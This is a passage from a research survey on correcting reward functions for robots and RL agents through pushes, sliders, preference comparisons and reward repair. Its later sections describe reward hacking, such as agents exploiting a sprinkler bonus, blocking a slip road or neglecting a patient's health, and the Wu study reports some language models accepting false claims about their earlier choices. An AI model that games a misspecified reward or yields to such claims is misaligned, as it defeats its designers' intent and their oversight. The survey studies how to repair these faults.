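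A high correlation need not mean that the weights were right, because the researchers chose the target numbers. In the delivery task they set −5 for asphalt, −2 for grass, −1 for path length, and −0.1 each for paved ground and concrete. Participants had only the verbal instructions. If each feature varies equally across the test cases, a reward that penalised only asphalt would have a correlation of 0.91 with this target, well above CRED's median. The measure mainly tests whether the algorithm identified the feature in the instructions. It is a much weaker test of whether six choices can determine how many metres of grass are as bad as one metre of asphalt.

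### Pushes that change several features

People can also correct a robot arm by pushing it. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) treats a push as evidence about the reward weights. An ordinary robot would treat the push as a disturbance and return to its old path, but this one compares the pushed trajectory with the planned one, changes its weights to favour the pushed one, and replans while the person is still there.

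A push usually changes more than the feature the person wants to correct. Suppose someone pushes a robot's arm down so that it carries a mug closer to the table, and the push lowers the mug by 10 centimetres but also moves it 3 centimetres closer to a laptop. If each weight changes in proportion to the change in its feature, the robot learns to keep the mug low and also, about a third as strongly, to keep it near the laptop. The person then has to make another correction to undo the second effect.

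Bajcsy, Dragan and two colleagues address this problem in a 2018 paper on learning "one feature at a time". Its abstract appears in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave*, a 2018 news item from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Their algorithm identifies the single feature that the person most likely meant to change and updates only that feature's weight. In the example, it would update the height weight, not the laptop weight. A rule for picking the feature needs a sensible way to compare centimetres with degrees of tilt. If a feature is badly scaled, the rule could assign it corrections meant for another.

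A user study compared this method with updating all the weights at once. People taught the robot better one feature at a time, especially when the task required changing several features. This is somewhat surprising, since changing two features may take two pushes, but avoiding unwanted changes seems to have mattered more than the extra pushes.

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a longer account of this line of work, describes the experiments on a robot arm with seven joints. As in the mushroom task, the researchers chose the target behaviour. They told participants what it was and asked them to achieve it with as little interaction as possible. Participants pushed the arm, and the algorithm calculated the change in weight from the push.

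A single push can be misleading if it is part of a longer correction. Someone might lift a robot's arm over a vase and then lower it on the far side. If the robot learned from the lift alone, it would conclude that higher is better. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) makes this general objection to treating pushes as independent events, and presents a method that learns from them together. Mehta and Losey (2023), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, combine pushes with demonstrations and comparisons.

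Updating one weight also fails if the reward has no feature for what the person means. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, point out that even a robot that tracks its uncertainty usually assumes that one of its candidate rewards is right. If a robot arm's reward has no feature for distance from the laptop, the robot may interpret a push away from the laptop as a preference about height.

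When the reward lacks a feature, the remedy is a structural edit, which people can help make without writing code. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a person teaches the missing feature by guiding the robot arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to well clear of it. The algorithm learns the feature from these movements and adds it to the reward.

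### Corrections as comparisons

Any correction also implies a comparison, since the person presumably prefers the new path to the one the robot planned. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, apply this idea to 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. Their method compares the corrected path with the planned one at 30 matching points. It assumes only that the correction is better than the plan, not that it is the best possible path.

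The timing of a correction provides additional comparisons. People usually let a robot continue while it does well, so Wang and Fitzgerald assume that its behaviour gets steadily worse in the moments before someone steps in. They therefore treat each of these moments as better than the next. Assuming instead that the behaviour first improves and then gets worse gave poorer results.

Comparisons from the corrected path were especially good for inferring the robot's intended goal, while comparisons from the moments before the correction were better for predicting when the person would step in. In the tests used to choose a model, timing predictions were off by an average of 0.94 seconds with the earlier comparisons and 1.18 seconds with those from the corrected path. The combined method worked about as well on people whose corrections were not in its training data.

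Wang and Fitzgerald did not train a robot on the learned values, so it is unclear whether those values would reduce the need for further corrections. The values would also be hard to edit by hand, because the version that worked was a small neural network, which has no single weight for a person to change. With the 30-point comparisons, the network had an error of 0.07 in the inferred goal, where 0 is perfect, while a linear function of the same features had an error of 1.57.

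### Saying how much better

None of these methods asks directly about size. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, do so with a slider that runs from a strong preference for one trajectory, through no preference, to a strong preference for the other. They assume that its position is proportional to the difference in reward until it reaches the end:

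$$\psi = \frac{r(P) - r(Q)}{k}$$

Here $\psi$ is the slider's position, from −1 to 1, and $k$ is the difference at which this person pushes it all the way. People use sliders differently, so the algorithm has to learn $k$ along with the weights.

If its owner answered perfectly, two slider settings could determine the delivery robot's spill penalty. Suppose she sets the slider at 0.5 in favour of a route that is 5 minutes faster and otherwise identical. If a minute is worth 1 point, $k$ is 10. She then sets it at 0.1 in favour of route B, which avoids a spill but takes 4 minutes longer than route A. This means B is better by 1 point, so the spill penalty is 5 points. If she had only chosen B over A, her answer would have shown only that the penalty is more than 4 points.

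Real answers are much less precise. Wilde and colleagues set the standard deviation of the error at 0.35, based on pilot trials. An error of that size in the owner's second answer would change the implied penalty to 1.5 or 8.5. The algorithm needs many answers to average out such errors. Wilde and colleagues suspect that the standard deviation is high partly because of a poor model of how people use sliders.

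They tested the slider in two online studies with 18 and 14 people, who taught a robot to serve a drink. Participants answered ten questions with the slider and ten by choosing between two trajectories, with an "about equal" option. The slider led to significantly better predictions of ten further slider answers. But people liked the robot's resulting behaviour about equally under both methods, and they found the slider slightly harder to use and no more expressive.

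The extra information about size therefore improved the learned reward without clearly improving the behaviour. The task may have been too easy to show a difference, because the robot had only 120 trajectories to choose from and would often choose the same one under slightly different weights.

### Exploring groups of behaviours

*Interactive Reward Tuning* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to direct editing by showing people the weights. The system first trains a policy that can follow many weightings of the same reward. It then generates many behaviours and displays each as a point on a map, with similar behaviours close together. When the user selects a cluster, the system shows sample videos, charts of the movement and the range of weights that produced those behaviours.

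In their example, a simulated walker has to do the splits. The reward has four terms: the angle between the thighs, closeness to the ground, straight legs and a straight torso. The user sees that walkers from one cluster, which puts most of its weight on straightness, keep their bodies straight and fall over. Another cluster favours the first two terms and produces real attempts at the splits. The user filters out walkers that tip over or bend their legs, and ends with weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The user chooses these weights by looking at the behaviour they produce, and so doesn't have to guess beforehand what a weight of 0.4 will do.

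Shi and colleagues measured performance only with simulated users, who searched for a target among 200 random points on a plane. A score of 1 means finding the target exactly. After about 15 queries, their method averaged 0.95 or 0.97, depending on the model of the user, compared with 0.93 or 0.90 for pairwise comparisons. The simulation assumes that the map groups behaviours well and that users can judge the average quality of a cluster. If each choice halves the candidates, eight choices can reduce 200 points to one. A real person might have to watch several videos for each choice, and the number of queries does not reflect that work.

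People have tested a related interface in which users choose between two groups of behaviours and the system turns each choice into many pairwise comparisons (Shi, 2026, *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*). *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, a news item from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, reports that simulated skeletons performed up to 60 per cent better when people used this interface than when they compared behaviours side by side. That figure is the best case, and the number of people was small. The result supports letting people explore and compare groups, but it doesn't test whether they choose better weights when they can see the weights.

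## How stable preference answers are

Choosing between two behaviours is easier than setting weights, but preference comparisons are a dependable way to correct a reward function only if people would stand by their choices and the algorithm interprets those choices correctly. Recent experiments cast some doubt on both assumptions.

### Swapped choices

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested the first assumption with a method from psychology called a choice-blindness experiment. Researchers ask people to choose between two things, secretly hand them the one they rejected, and ask why they chose it. In the original study, which used photographs of faces, people noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time.

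Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of short responses from an AI assistant. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic collected to train reward models. For half the pairs, a second page showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. In four of these ten cases, the response shown was the one the participant had rejected. The page did not show the other response or a label such as A or B, so participants had to rely on memory.

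Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, or 9 per cent. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants never objected. The other 11 objected to 18 of their 44 swaps, which is fewer than half.

Wu had language models sort the written reasons by the response they fitted, and then checked the results by hand.

| What the participant wrote | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| This is not the response I chose | 18 | 9% |
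| A reason that fits the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| A reason that fits the response they had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Vague praise that could fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

In 42 trials, people justified a choice they had not made by citing features of the response they had rejected. One participant had preferred an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. When the page showed the other response as their choice, the participant praised it as specific and accurate, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet. A person's stated reason may therefore have nothing to do with their choice, which is a risk for methods that ask which feature mattered. These trials don't show how often that happens when the responses aren't swapped.

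People who fail to notice a swap may still have had a real preference when they first chose. In 69 trials, people gave reasons that fitted their original choice. They seem to have remembered what they liked, and either skimmed the second page or didn't bother to object. Nine participants who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. A person can also have a slight but real preference between two good responses and find it easy to defend either.

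Missed swaps also don't put false labels into ordinary training data, because annotation platforms record the original choice. Wu didn't show participants the same pairs again, which would have been necessary to measure how often their choices change, and the paper leaves this to future work. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, where chance is 50, so many of the pairs may have been close. But low agreement doesn't show that each person's answers are unstable, because two people can disagree about a pair even if each would always give the same answer.

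Misreporting people's choices back to them may also change their later choices. Wu cites earlier studies in which swapping the faces people had chosen influenced their later choices, and secretly reversing their answers to a political survey shifted how they intended to vote. An interface that reminds people of their earlier comparisons therefore needs to report them accurately.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

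Wu tested how much unreliable labels harm reward models by training them on 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs with 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of the labels reversed. The test set was 8,552 new pairs with their original labels. The accuracy of the smaller model, which had 86 million parameters, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 per cent of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30 per cent. But its average gap in score between preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16 per cent of labels were reversed. For the larger model, which had two billion parameters, the gap halved at 33 per cent.

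The Bradley–Terry model predicts much of the shrinking gap between scores, which Wu treats as damage that does not show up in accuracy. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer response A to response B. The model then scores A higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, A wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the recorded comparisons, and its lead falls to 0.75. A system that picks the higher-scoring response still picks A, even though the lead has almost halved.

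Changes in ranking are better evidence of damage than changes in accuracy. With 10 per cent of labels reversed, the smaller model ranked 11 per cent of the test pairs differently from the one trained on the original labels, although its accuracy had hardly changed. Two models trained on the same labels would probably differ on some pairs too. The difference rose to 20 per cent of pairs when 30 per cent of labels were reversed at random, and to 40 per cent when Wu instead reversed the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest score gaps.

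Errors on close pairs may therefore do the most harm, and Wu argues that people are most likely to make them there. This is plausible, but the paper's evidence that weak preferences are easier to overwrite comes from language models, not people.

Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses and scored the picks with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the labels got worse and disappeared at 50 per cent, where the labels contain no information. Each model's own score for its pick kept rising with the number of candidates. This happens with any scoring rule, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of eight. Anyone who watched only this proxy reward would therefore see an improvement even when the picked responses were no better.

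Replacing people with language models may not solve the problem. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had just rejected. Nine accepted this no more than 1.5 per cent of the time, though some seem to have relied on the reasons they had already written. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5 per cent of the time when its first answer included reasons, but 52 per cent of the time when it contained only a label. Wu also described the models' choices correctly but told them that the other response was much better. Among the 13 models properly tested this way, the median model agreed 91 per cent of the time. None of these models is among today's strongest.

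### Ratings that vary

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two existing datasets for people who had rated the same thing more than once. The ratings ran from 0 to 100, so the results are not directly about pairwise choices. In one of them, PRISM, people rated chatbot responses. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100.

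Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for the same response differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no real opinion, and 14 as preferences that people had constructed on the spot. The classification depends on the researchers' own reading of each case. Because they selected cases with large differences, their sample illustrates unstable ratings but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

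In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts helpfully. Three pairs of prompts contained nearly the same request in different words, and a person's two ratings within a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

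Comparisons can be stable even when ratings are not. Someone might rate two responses 87 and 70 one day and 60 and 40 the next, but would choose the first both times. The dataset also had four pairs of prompts in which the researcher who judged them considered one clearly more harmful. People rated the milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9 per cent of cases. This suggests that people's rankings are steadier than their scores, although the figure excludes smaller reversals and comes from only four pairs.

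The paper's main result uses a different measure. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme with at least five ratings:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of that person's ratings}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within the theme as across prompts in general, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. People with below-median ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the rest. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

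The ratio does not measure whether people would repeat their answers. Suppose someone rates five privacy prompts 20, 30, 50, 80 and 90 because they range from harmless to serious, and would give the same ratings next month. The variance of these ratings is 744. If random sets of her ratings have an average variance of 800, her ratio is 0.93, close to what someone with no real preferences would get. Another person could rate all five prompts 90 today and 40 next month, and the ratio would be 0 both times. Ratings near 100 also leave little room for variation, which may partly explain why the "consistent" annotators were stricter.

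The paper's more detailed results come from simulated panels of five annotators. The majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when panels were drawn from only the more consistent half of annotators instead of from everyone, and for 11 when they were drawn from only the less consistent half. These counts are hard to match to the 18.6 per cent. They also don't show which verdicts were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing annotators would improve a reward model.

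Small panels are unreliable in close cases. If 55 per cent of annotators consider a prompt harmful, the majority of a random panel of five will call it harmless 41 per cent of the time, even if no annotator ever changes a rating.

### Total reward or regret

Even a stable choice can mislead an algorithm that misinterprets it. When people compare short clips of behaviour, algorithms usually assume that they tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward, or partial return. In their study of the delivery game, Knox and colleagues argue that people instead judge how good the decisions in a clip are. They measure this by regret, which is how far the clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the formula is

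$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[R(\text{clip}) + V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

where $R$ is the total reward within the clip and $V^*$ is the highest total reward the agent can still earn from a given point. A clip in which every move is the best available has a regret of 0.

For example, a van might lose 1 point for each move, gain 1 for each coin and gain 50 for reaching its destination. Each coin disappears once the van collects it. The van starts five moves from the destination, so the most it can earn is 50 − 5 = 45. One clip shows the van making two moves towards the destination, and the other shows it making two moves away and collecting a coin on each.

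| | Towards the destination | Away, with two coins |
|---|---|---|
| Reward within the clip | −2 | 0 |
| Best total from the end of the clip | 50 − 3 = 47 | 50 − 7 = 43 |
| Regret | 45 − (−2 + 47) = 0 | 45 − (0 + 43) = 2 |

The second clip, which shows the coins, is better by 2 points on total reward, so the logistic formula predicts that 88 per cent of people will choose it. If the same formula uses regret, it predicts that 88 per cent will choose the first clip, which shows the move towards the destination, because that clip is better by 2 points on regret.

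Suppose the van's owner chooses the first clip because she wants her parcel delivered. An algorithm that assumes she compares total rewards will infer that two ordinary moves are worth more than two moves with coins. It may then lower the weight on coins, and enough answers like this could teach the van to avoid coins even when they lie on its route. The correction has this off-target effect even though the owner's choice was sensible and she would repeat it.

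Knox and colleagues compared the regret model and the total-reward model on 1,812 choices by 50 people who had learned the rules of the delivery game. The geometric mean of the probability given to the choice a person actually made was 57 per cent for the regret model and 54 per cent for the total-reward model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The regret model fits better, but both models leave most of the variation unexplained. The regret model also led to near-optimal behaviour more often when there were few answers to learn from, though both models always led to it with the largest sets of answers.

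The regret model assumes that people recognise good decisions, which is less likely to hold in unfamiliar tasks. It is also harder to use, because the algorithm has to estimate the best possible behaviour under each candidate reward function. The two models make the same predictions when both clips start in the same situation, have predictable results and run to the end of the task. The difference between them therefore matters more for clips of robots than for single responses from a language model.

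### Getting people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people answer rather than what the algorithm assumes. They taught participants the rewards in the delivery game so that everyone worked from the same values. They then tested three ways of steering people towards one preference model or the other, comparing each with a control group.

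| Method | Target model | People steered | Answers fitted the target better | Learned reward led to better behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each clip's total reward or regret | Total reward | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training people to calculate it | Total reward | 10 | Yes | No |
| | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, testing in another | Total reward | 10 | Yes | Yes |
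| | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Total reward | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to steer people towards comparing paths by total reward or by regret. Showing people these values is only a proof of concept, since an interface that could calculate them would already have the true reward. Training people and rewording the question are practical. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?". The total-reward version asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and the regret version asked which path reflected better decision-making. The wording had a small effect, but changing it takes no extra effort.

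Training people to answer as the preference model assumes did not always improve the learned reward function. People trained to compare total rewards did so, but the algorithm learned worse reward functions from their answers than from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the total-reward model, under which reward functions that lead to different behaviour can predict the same choices.

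The failure of regret training to carry over to a second game has a simpler explanation. Calculating regret is hard work, and participants trained on it reported more trouble concentrating than those trained on total reward. They also had less room to improve, because untrained people's answers in that game already fitted regret better than trained people's answers fitted total reward. This better fit supports the view that people naturally judge decisions.

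Rewording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to random places, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked one group which path they would "prefer to start with" because they wanted people to consider where the van ended up, including any luck. Instead, the answers shifted significantly towards regret, which ignores luck.

Most of these groups were small, and the statistical tests again treat each person's answers as independent, so the results are less certain than they appear. The judgments in the last column were made by reading graphs, without a statistical test. But the experiments show that people with the same values can give different answers depending on what they think the question means. Someone correcting a robot should at least know whether to judge the outcome or the decision.

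### What people overlook

People also give unreliable answers when they miss something or change their criteria partway through. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had just compared 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving cans. One participant missed a light collision between a can and the table. Another first treated a knocked-over can as a serious failure because he thought the robot probably couldn't pick it up. After seeing the robot do so, he gave collisions a different priority. One set of weights fitted to all his answers will match neither his early view nor his later one.

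Lyu and colleagues designed their interface, FARPLS, to reduce these problems. It begins with pairs that show a wide range of behaviour, so people can settle their criteria early. People can use buttons to replay important moments, such as collisions, and charts to see where a trajectory is unusual. The charts can include contact force, which matters to people but isn't visible on video. About once every ten pairs, the system repeats an earlier pair and suggests a rest if the answer has changed.

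In a study with 42 people who each compared 105 pairs of videos, those who used FARPLS answered more consistently than those who saw only the videos and a progress bar. The FARPLS users also found it easier to form criteria and didn't report significantly greater mental load, but they took longer. The study doesn't separate the effect of the charts from that of the reminders. The charts could also make answers more consistent by drawing everyone's attention to whatever feature is most unusual, whether or not it matters. A stronger test would check whether people's answers led to a better robot.

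*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that arranges video clips in a circular tree, with similar behaviours on the same branch. Users pick two branches, move clips between the groups if they wish, and choose the better group. Coloured lines show earlier comparisons so that users can review them, and grey lines suggest new ones.

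When simulated users compared groups of clips instead of pairs, policies for six robot tasks earned 69 per cent more reward on average. In a separate evaluation, experts gave 87 per cent more preferences with the groupwise interface. The second figure doesn't measure whether those preferences were correct, and one mistake in a group judgment can produce several wrong preferences. For example, an earlier groupwise method turned a comparison between two groups of five clips into 25 pairs. If one clip in the better group was actually worse than every clip in the other, five of those pairs would be wrong. Kompatscher and colleagues construct their training data differently and report lower error rates than with pairwise comparison, but users still have to notice any clip that doesn't belong in its group.

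## Repairing a hand-written reward with preferences

Fitting a whole reward function to comparisons takes many answers, and some of them will be unstable. Someone who has already written a reward by hand can keep it and use comparisons only to fix what is wrong with it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call their version of this idea Preference-Based Reward Repair, or PBRR. Inverse reward design treats the written numbers as evidence about what the designer meant. PBRR leaves them as they are and adds a correction:

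$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

Here $s$ is a state, $a$ is the action taken in it and $s'$ is the state that follows. Together they are called a transition. The correction $g$ depends on the whole transition, so it can lower the reward for one kind of transition without changing it for others. $g$ is a neural network, and in the first round it is zero everywhere.

Most of the hand-written rewards came from an existing set of benchmark tasks. A program that knew the true reward answered every comparison, so the experiments test the algorithm but not human judges.

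### How the loop works

Each round has four steps:

1. An algorithm trains a policy on the current reward, which in the first round is the written reward alone.
2. It records some trajectories from this policy and the same number from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
3. A judge compares every trajectory from the trained policy with every trajectory from the reference policy.
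4. The algorithm fits a fresh correction to all the answers so far, adds it to the written reward, and starts the next round.

One benchmark task shows why the reference policy matters. A robot on a small grid has to water tomatoes, and the true reward function rewards it for its first visit to each one. The hand-written reward function also rewards it for visiting a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered, so the robot goes to the sprinkler and stays there.

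If every comparison is between two trips to the sprinkler, the judge's answers show only which trip passed more tomatoes on the way. The correction then raises the reward along that path, and the robot never explores the top half of the grid. If the comparisons also include a reference policy that waters three tomatoes, the judge prefers it to the sprinkler trips. The correction therefore lowers the reward at the sprinkler, and the robot waters tomatoes instead, because the written reward also gives points for that.

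The reference policy doesn't have to be good. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced it with a randomly initialised one, the results were largely unchanged.

### What the objective prevents

When a choice contradicts the written reward, an algorithm can explain it by raising the reward of the preferred trajectory or by lowering the reward of the rejected one. The standard Bradley–Terry fit doesn't favour either. PBRR favours lowering, because many known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that pay too much for something. It chooses the correction that minimises

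$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2$$

where $D^+$ is the set of pairs that the original written reward ranks as the judge did, $D^-$ is the set that it ranks the other way, and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction along a trajectory, with later steps discounted. $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ is the standard preference loss, which is large when the corrected reward predicts the judge's answers badly. Without it, the best correction would always be zero.

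The $D^-$ term stops the algorithm from giving too much reward to whatever the judge prefers. Suppose the written reward scores the delivery robot's routes A and B at 2 and 0, and the owner chooses B. Raising B by 3 or lowering A by 3 would explain her choice equally well. But if a third route saves 2 minutes without a spill and scores 2, raising B to 3 would make the robot choose B over this better route. The $D^-$ term adds a penalty of 3² = 9 for raising B and none for lowering A.

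The $D^+$ term penalizes changes to rewards that already give the right ranking, which can hinder a needed correction. Suppose the owner also prefers a route that saves 7 minutes with one spill to route B. The written reward already ranks them this way, by 5 to 0. The reward needs a correction of −3 for every spill, which would lower the 7-minute route to 2 and keep it ahead. The $D^+$ term adds a penalty of 9 for this correction, which pushes training toward lowering the reward for something peculiar to route A instead of for the spill. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reduce the problem by dividing both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ by the number of pairs in $D^+$, so that the two penalties shrink as answers accumulate.

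With the standard objective alone, the same loop was less stable and performed worse on all four benchmark tasks. In the tomato task, the correction raised the reward for the three tomatoes that the reference policy visits, and the robot learned to visit those and neglect the ones on the right of the grid. Removing just one of the two penalties made results worse only in the insulin and pandemic tasks.

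### Results on four tasks

Optimising the written reward leads to reward hacking in every task.

| Task | Fault in the written reward | Resulting behaviour | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | Pays for visiting the sprinkler | The robot stays at the sprinkler | 361 |
| Merging self-driving cars onto a motorway | Pays for average speed instead of short journeys | The cars block the slip road so that motorway traffic moves fast | 361 |
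| Giving insulin to a simulated patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | The policy saves money at the expense of health | 1,521 |
| Setting lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Strict rules continue when infections are low | 6,241 |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with learning a reward from scratch and with optimising the unrepaired reward under a penalty for deviating from the reference policy. They also tested another repair method, which Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues developed for robots in *Residual Reward Models* (2025). Like PBRR, it adds a learned correction to a hand-written reward, but it uses the standard objective and has no reference policy. Some versions of the methods compared with PBRR combined learning with the deviation penalty.

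After two rounds, PBRR was well ahead of every alternative on three tasks and level with learning from scratch on the motorway task. By the end, it matched or beat the alternatives on every task, and its policies outperformed the reference policies. With nine runs per method, PBRR's lead over each alternative was statistically significant in at least one round on every task except the motorway one.

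Learning a reward function from scratch was difficult even with the tomatoes. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned function rewarded the robot whenever it entered a square with a tomato, so the robot stayed at a single tomato. The answers had shown that visiting more tomatoes was better, but the algorithm had not learned that only the first visit to each tomato should count.

The repaired rewards also worked for policies trained from scratch, which came close to the best achievable performance on the motorway, insulin and pandemic tasks. On the insulin task, performance fell when training ran for much longer than it had during the repair, presumably because the reward still had faults that policies did not learn to exploit in the shorter training.

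PBRR needs fewer comparisons than competing methods, but the number is still large. Two rounds take 722 comparisons for the tomato task and 12,482 for the pandemic task. The contractors in the study by Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison. At that pace, the tomato task would take about 36 to 60 minutes and the pandemic task about 10 to 17 hours. Those contractors watched clips of one or two seconds, whereas someone judging lockdown policies would have to compare two sequences of 192 decisions. However, the 6,241 pairs in a pandemic round involve only 158 different trajectories, so ranking those 158 would settle every pair.

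### Simulated mistakes and real volunteers

The simulated judge in the PBRR experiments sometimes made mistakes because it followed the Bradley–Terry formula. In the tomato task, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that raising the judge's noise by a tenth had no effect, but doubling it harmed performance. Doubling the noise means that a judge who used to rank a given pair correctly 90 per cent of the time does so only 75 per cent of the time.

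Cao and colleagues tested their method on a task where a robot arm presses a button, reversing some of the preference answers at random. With 10 per cent of answers reversed, the arm succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time when the correction started from a hand-written reward, and 16 per cent when the reward was learned from comparisons alone. With 15 per cent reversed, the success rates fell to 46 and 2.3 per cent. A good hand-written reward can therefore offset some wrong answers, but a small increase in errors can remove much of the benefit.

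Both tests use random errors, which tend to cancel out over many answers. People can also make the same mistake every time, such as missing a light collision, or judging the decisions in a clip when the algorithm assumes they are judging the clip's total reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues partly avoid the second problem by comparing whole trajectories on most tasks, since the two ways of judging often agree there. But the first problem was not tested, because the program that answered the comparisons could not miss anything the true reward measured.

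Cao and colleagues also ran a small test with people. Five volunteers answered 400 comparisons in total about a robot arm opening a window. The arm learned faster and succeeded more often when the algorithm corrected a simple written reward for moving the hand towards the object than when it learned from the answers alone. However, the screen showed each clip's total reward above the animation. The volunteers were told to treat this as a rough guide, but in the delivery-game experiments, seeing such totals changed people's answers to fit them. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well people would do without the numbers.

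### When the written reward lacks a feature

PBRR's correction can supply a term the designer left out, as long as the network's input contains the relevant information. In one extra test, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the vehicle-speed term from the true reward of the motorway task and used the rest as the hand-written reward. One round of 361 comparisons was enough to repair it.

In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) tried to learn a missing feature from real people's answers. Fifteen licensed drivers compared simulated trajectories of a car driving near another car that changes lanes. The reward began with four hand-written features for staying in lane, keeping speed, heading along the road and avoiding collisions. An algorithm then added a fifth, a small neural network whose inputs were the car's position across the road,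 its distance from the other car, its heading and its speed.

Each driver answered 100 comparisons. The algorithm used 70 to train the network and 30 to choose among training runs. On 75 further comparisons, the extra feature improved accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2 to 21 per cent. If the feature made no difference, at least 14 drivers would improve by chance in about one in 2,000 studies. But the smallest gains amount to only one or two answers. The exception, user 3, already had the most predictable answers under the four original features, which left the least room for improvement.

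The new feature may not account for all of the improvement, because training also readjusted the weights on the four original ones. It was also unlikely to capture something entirely new. The researchers generated every comparison by optimising different weightings of the original features, so a quality that those features did not measure would vary only by chance. Katz and colleagues suggest learning the feature while still collecting comparisons, so that the algorithm could choose pairs that test it.

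To see what the network had learned, Katz and colleagues held some of its inputs fixed and plotted its output as the others changed. For user 1, the output peaked when the car pointed straight down the road and dropped when the car was close to the other car or off the road. It was highest just to the left of the other car, which they read as a wish to keep up with traffic. But the plot was the same in front of the other car as behind it, because the network's input gave only the distance between the two. When they added a fifth input showing whether the gap was growing, the plot indicated that user 1 preferred to be in front. The extra input did not have the same effect for every user.

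The learned feature was partly interpretable, but it mixed heading, lane position and collision avoidance, which the reward already had as separate features. This would make later direct edits risky. For some drivers, the network gave higher reward for turning right, and the weight on the hand-written heading feature was large enough to cancel this out. Someone who lowered that weight to loosen the steering slightly might get a car that veers right. The same risk applies to any hand-written reward with a learned correction, because the weights on the hand-written features alone no longer determine the behaviour.

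With the original four features, nearly all the drivers' rewards led to almost identical trajectories. With the fifth feature, the trajectories differed, and all except user 3's stayed on the road and avoided collisions. The drivers were not asked whether they liked the personalised trajectories better.

People can also supply a missing reward term by pointing at bad behaviour and explaining it. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method in which the user marks a stretch of behaviour and names the feature or action at fault, or writes a rule such as "more than five orders in a week". The algorithm generates 10,000 variants that keep the stated fault and randomise everything else, trains a network to recognise them, and penalises the policy for similar behaviour.

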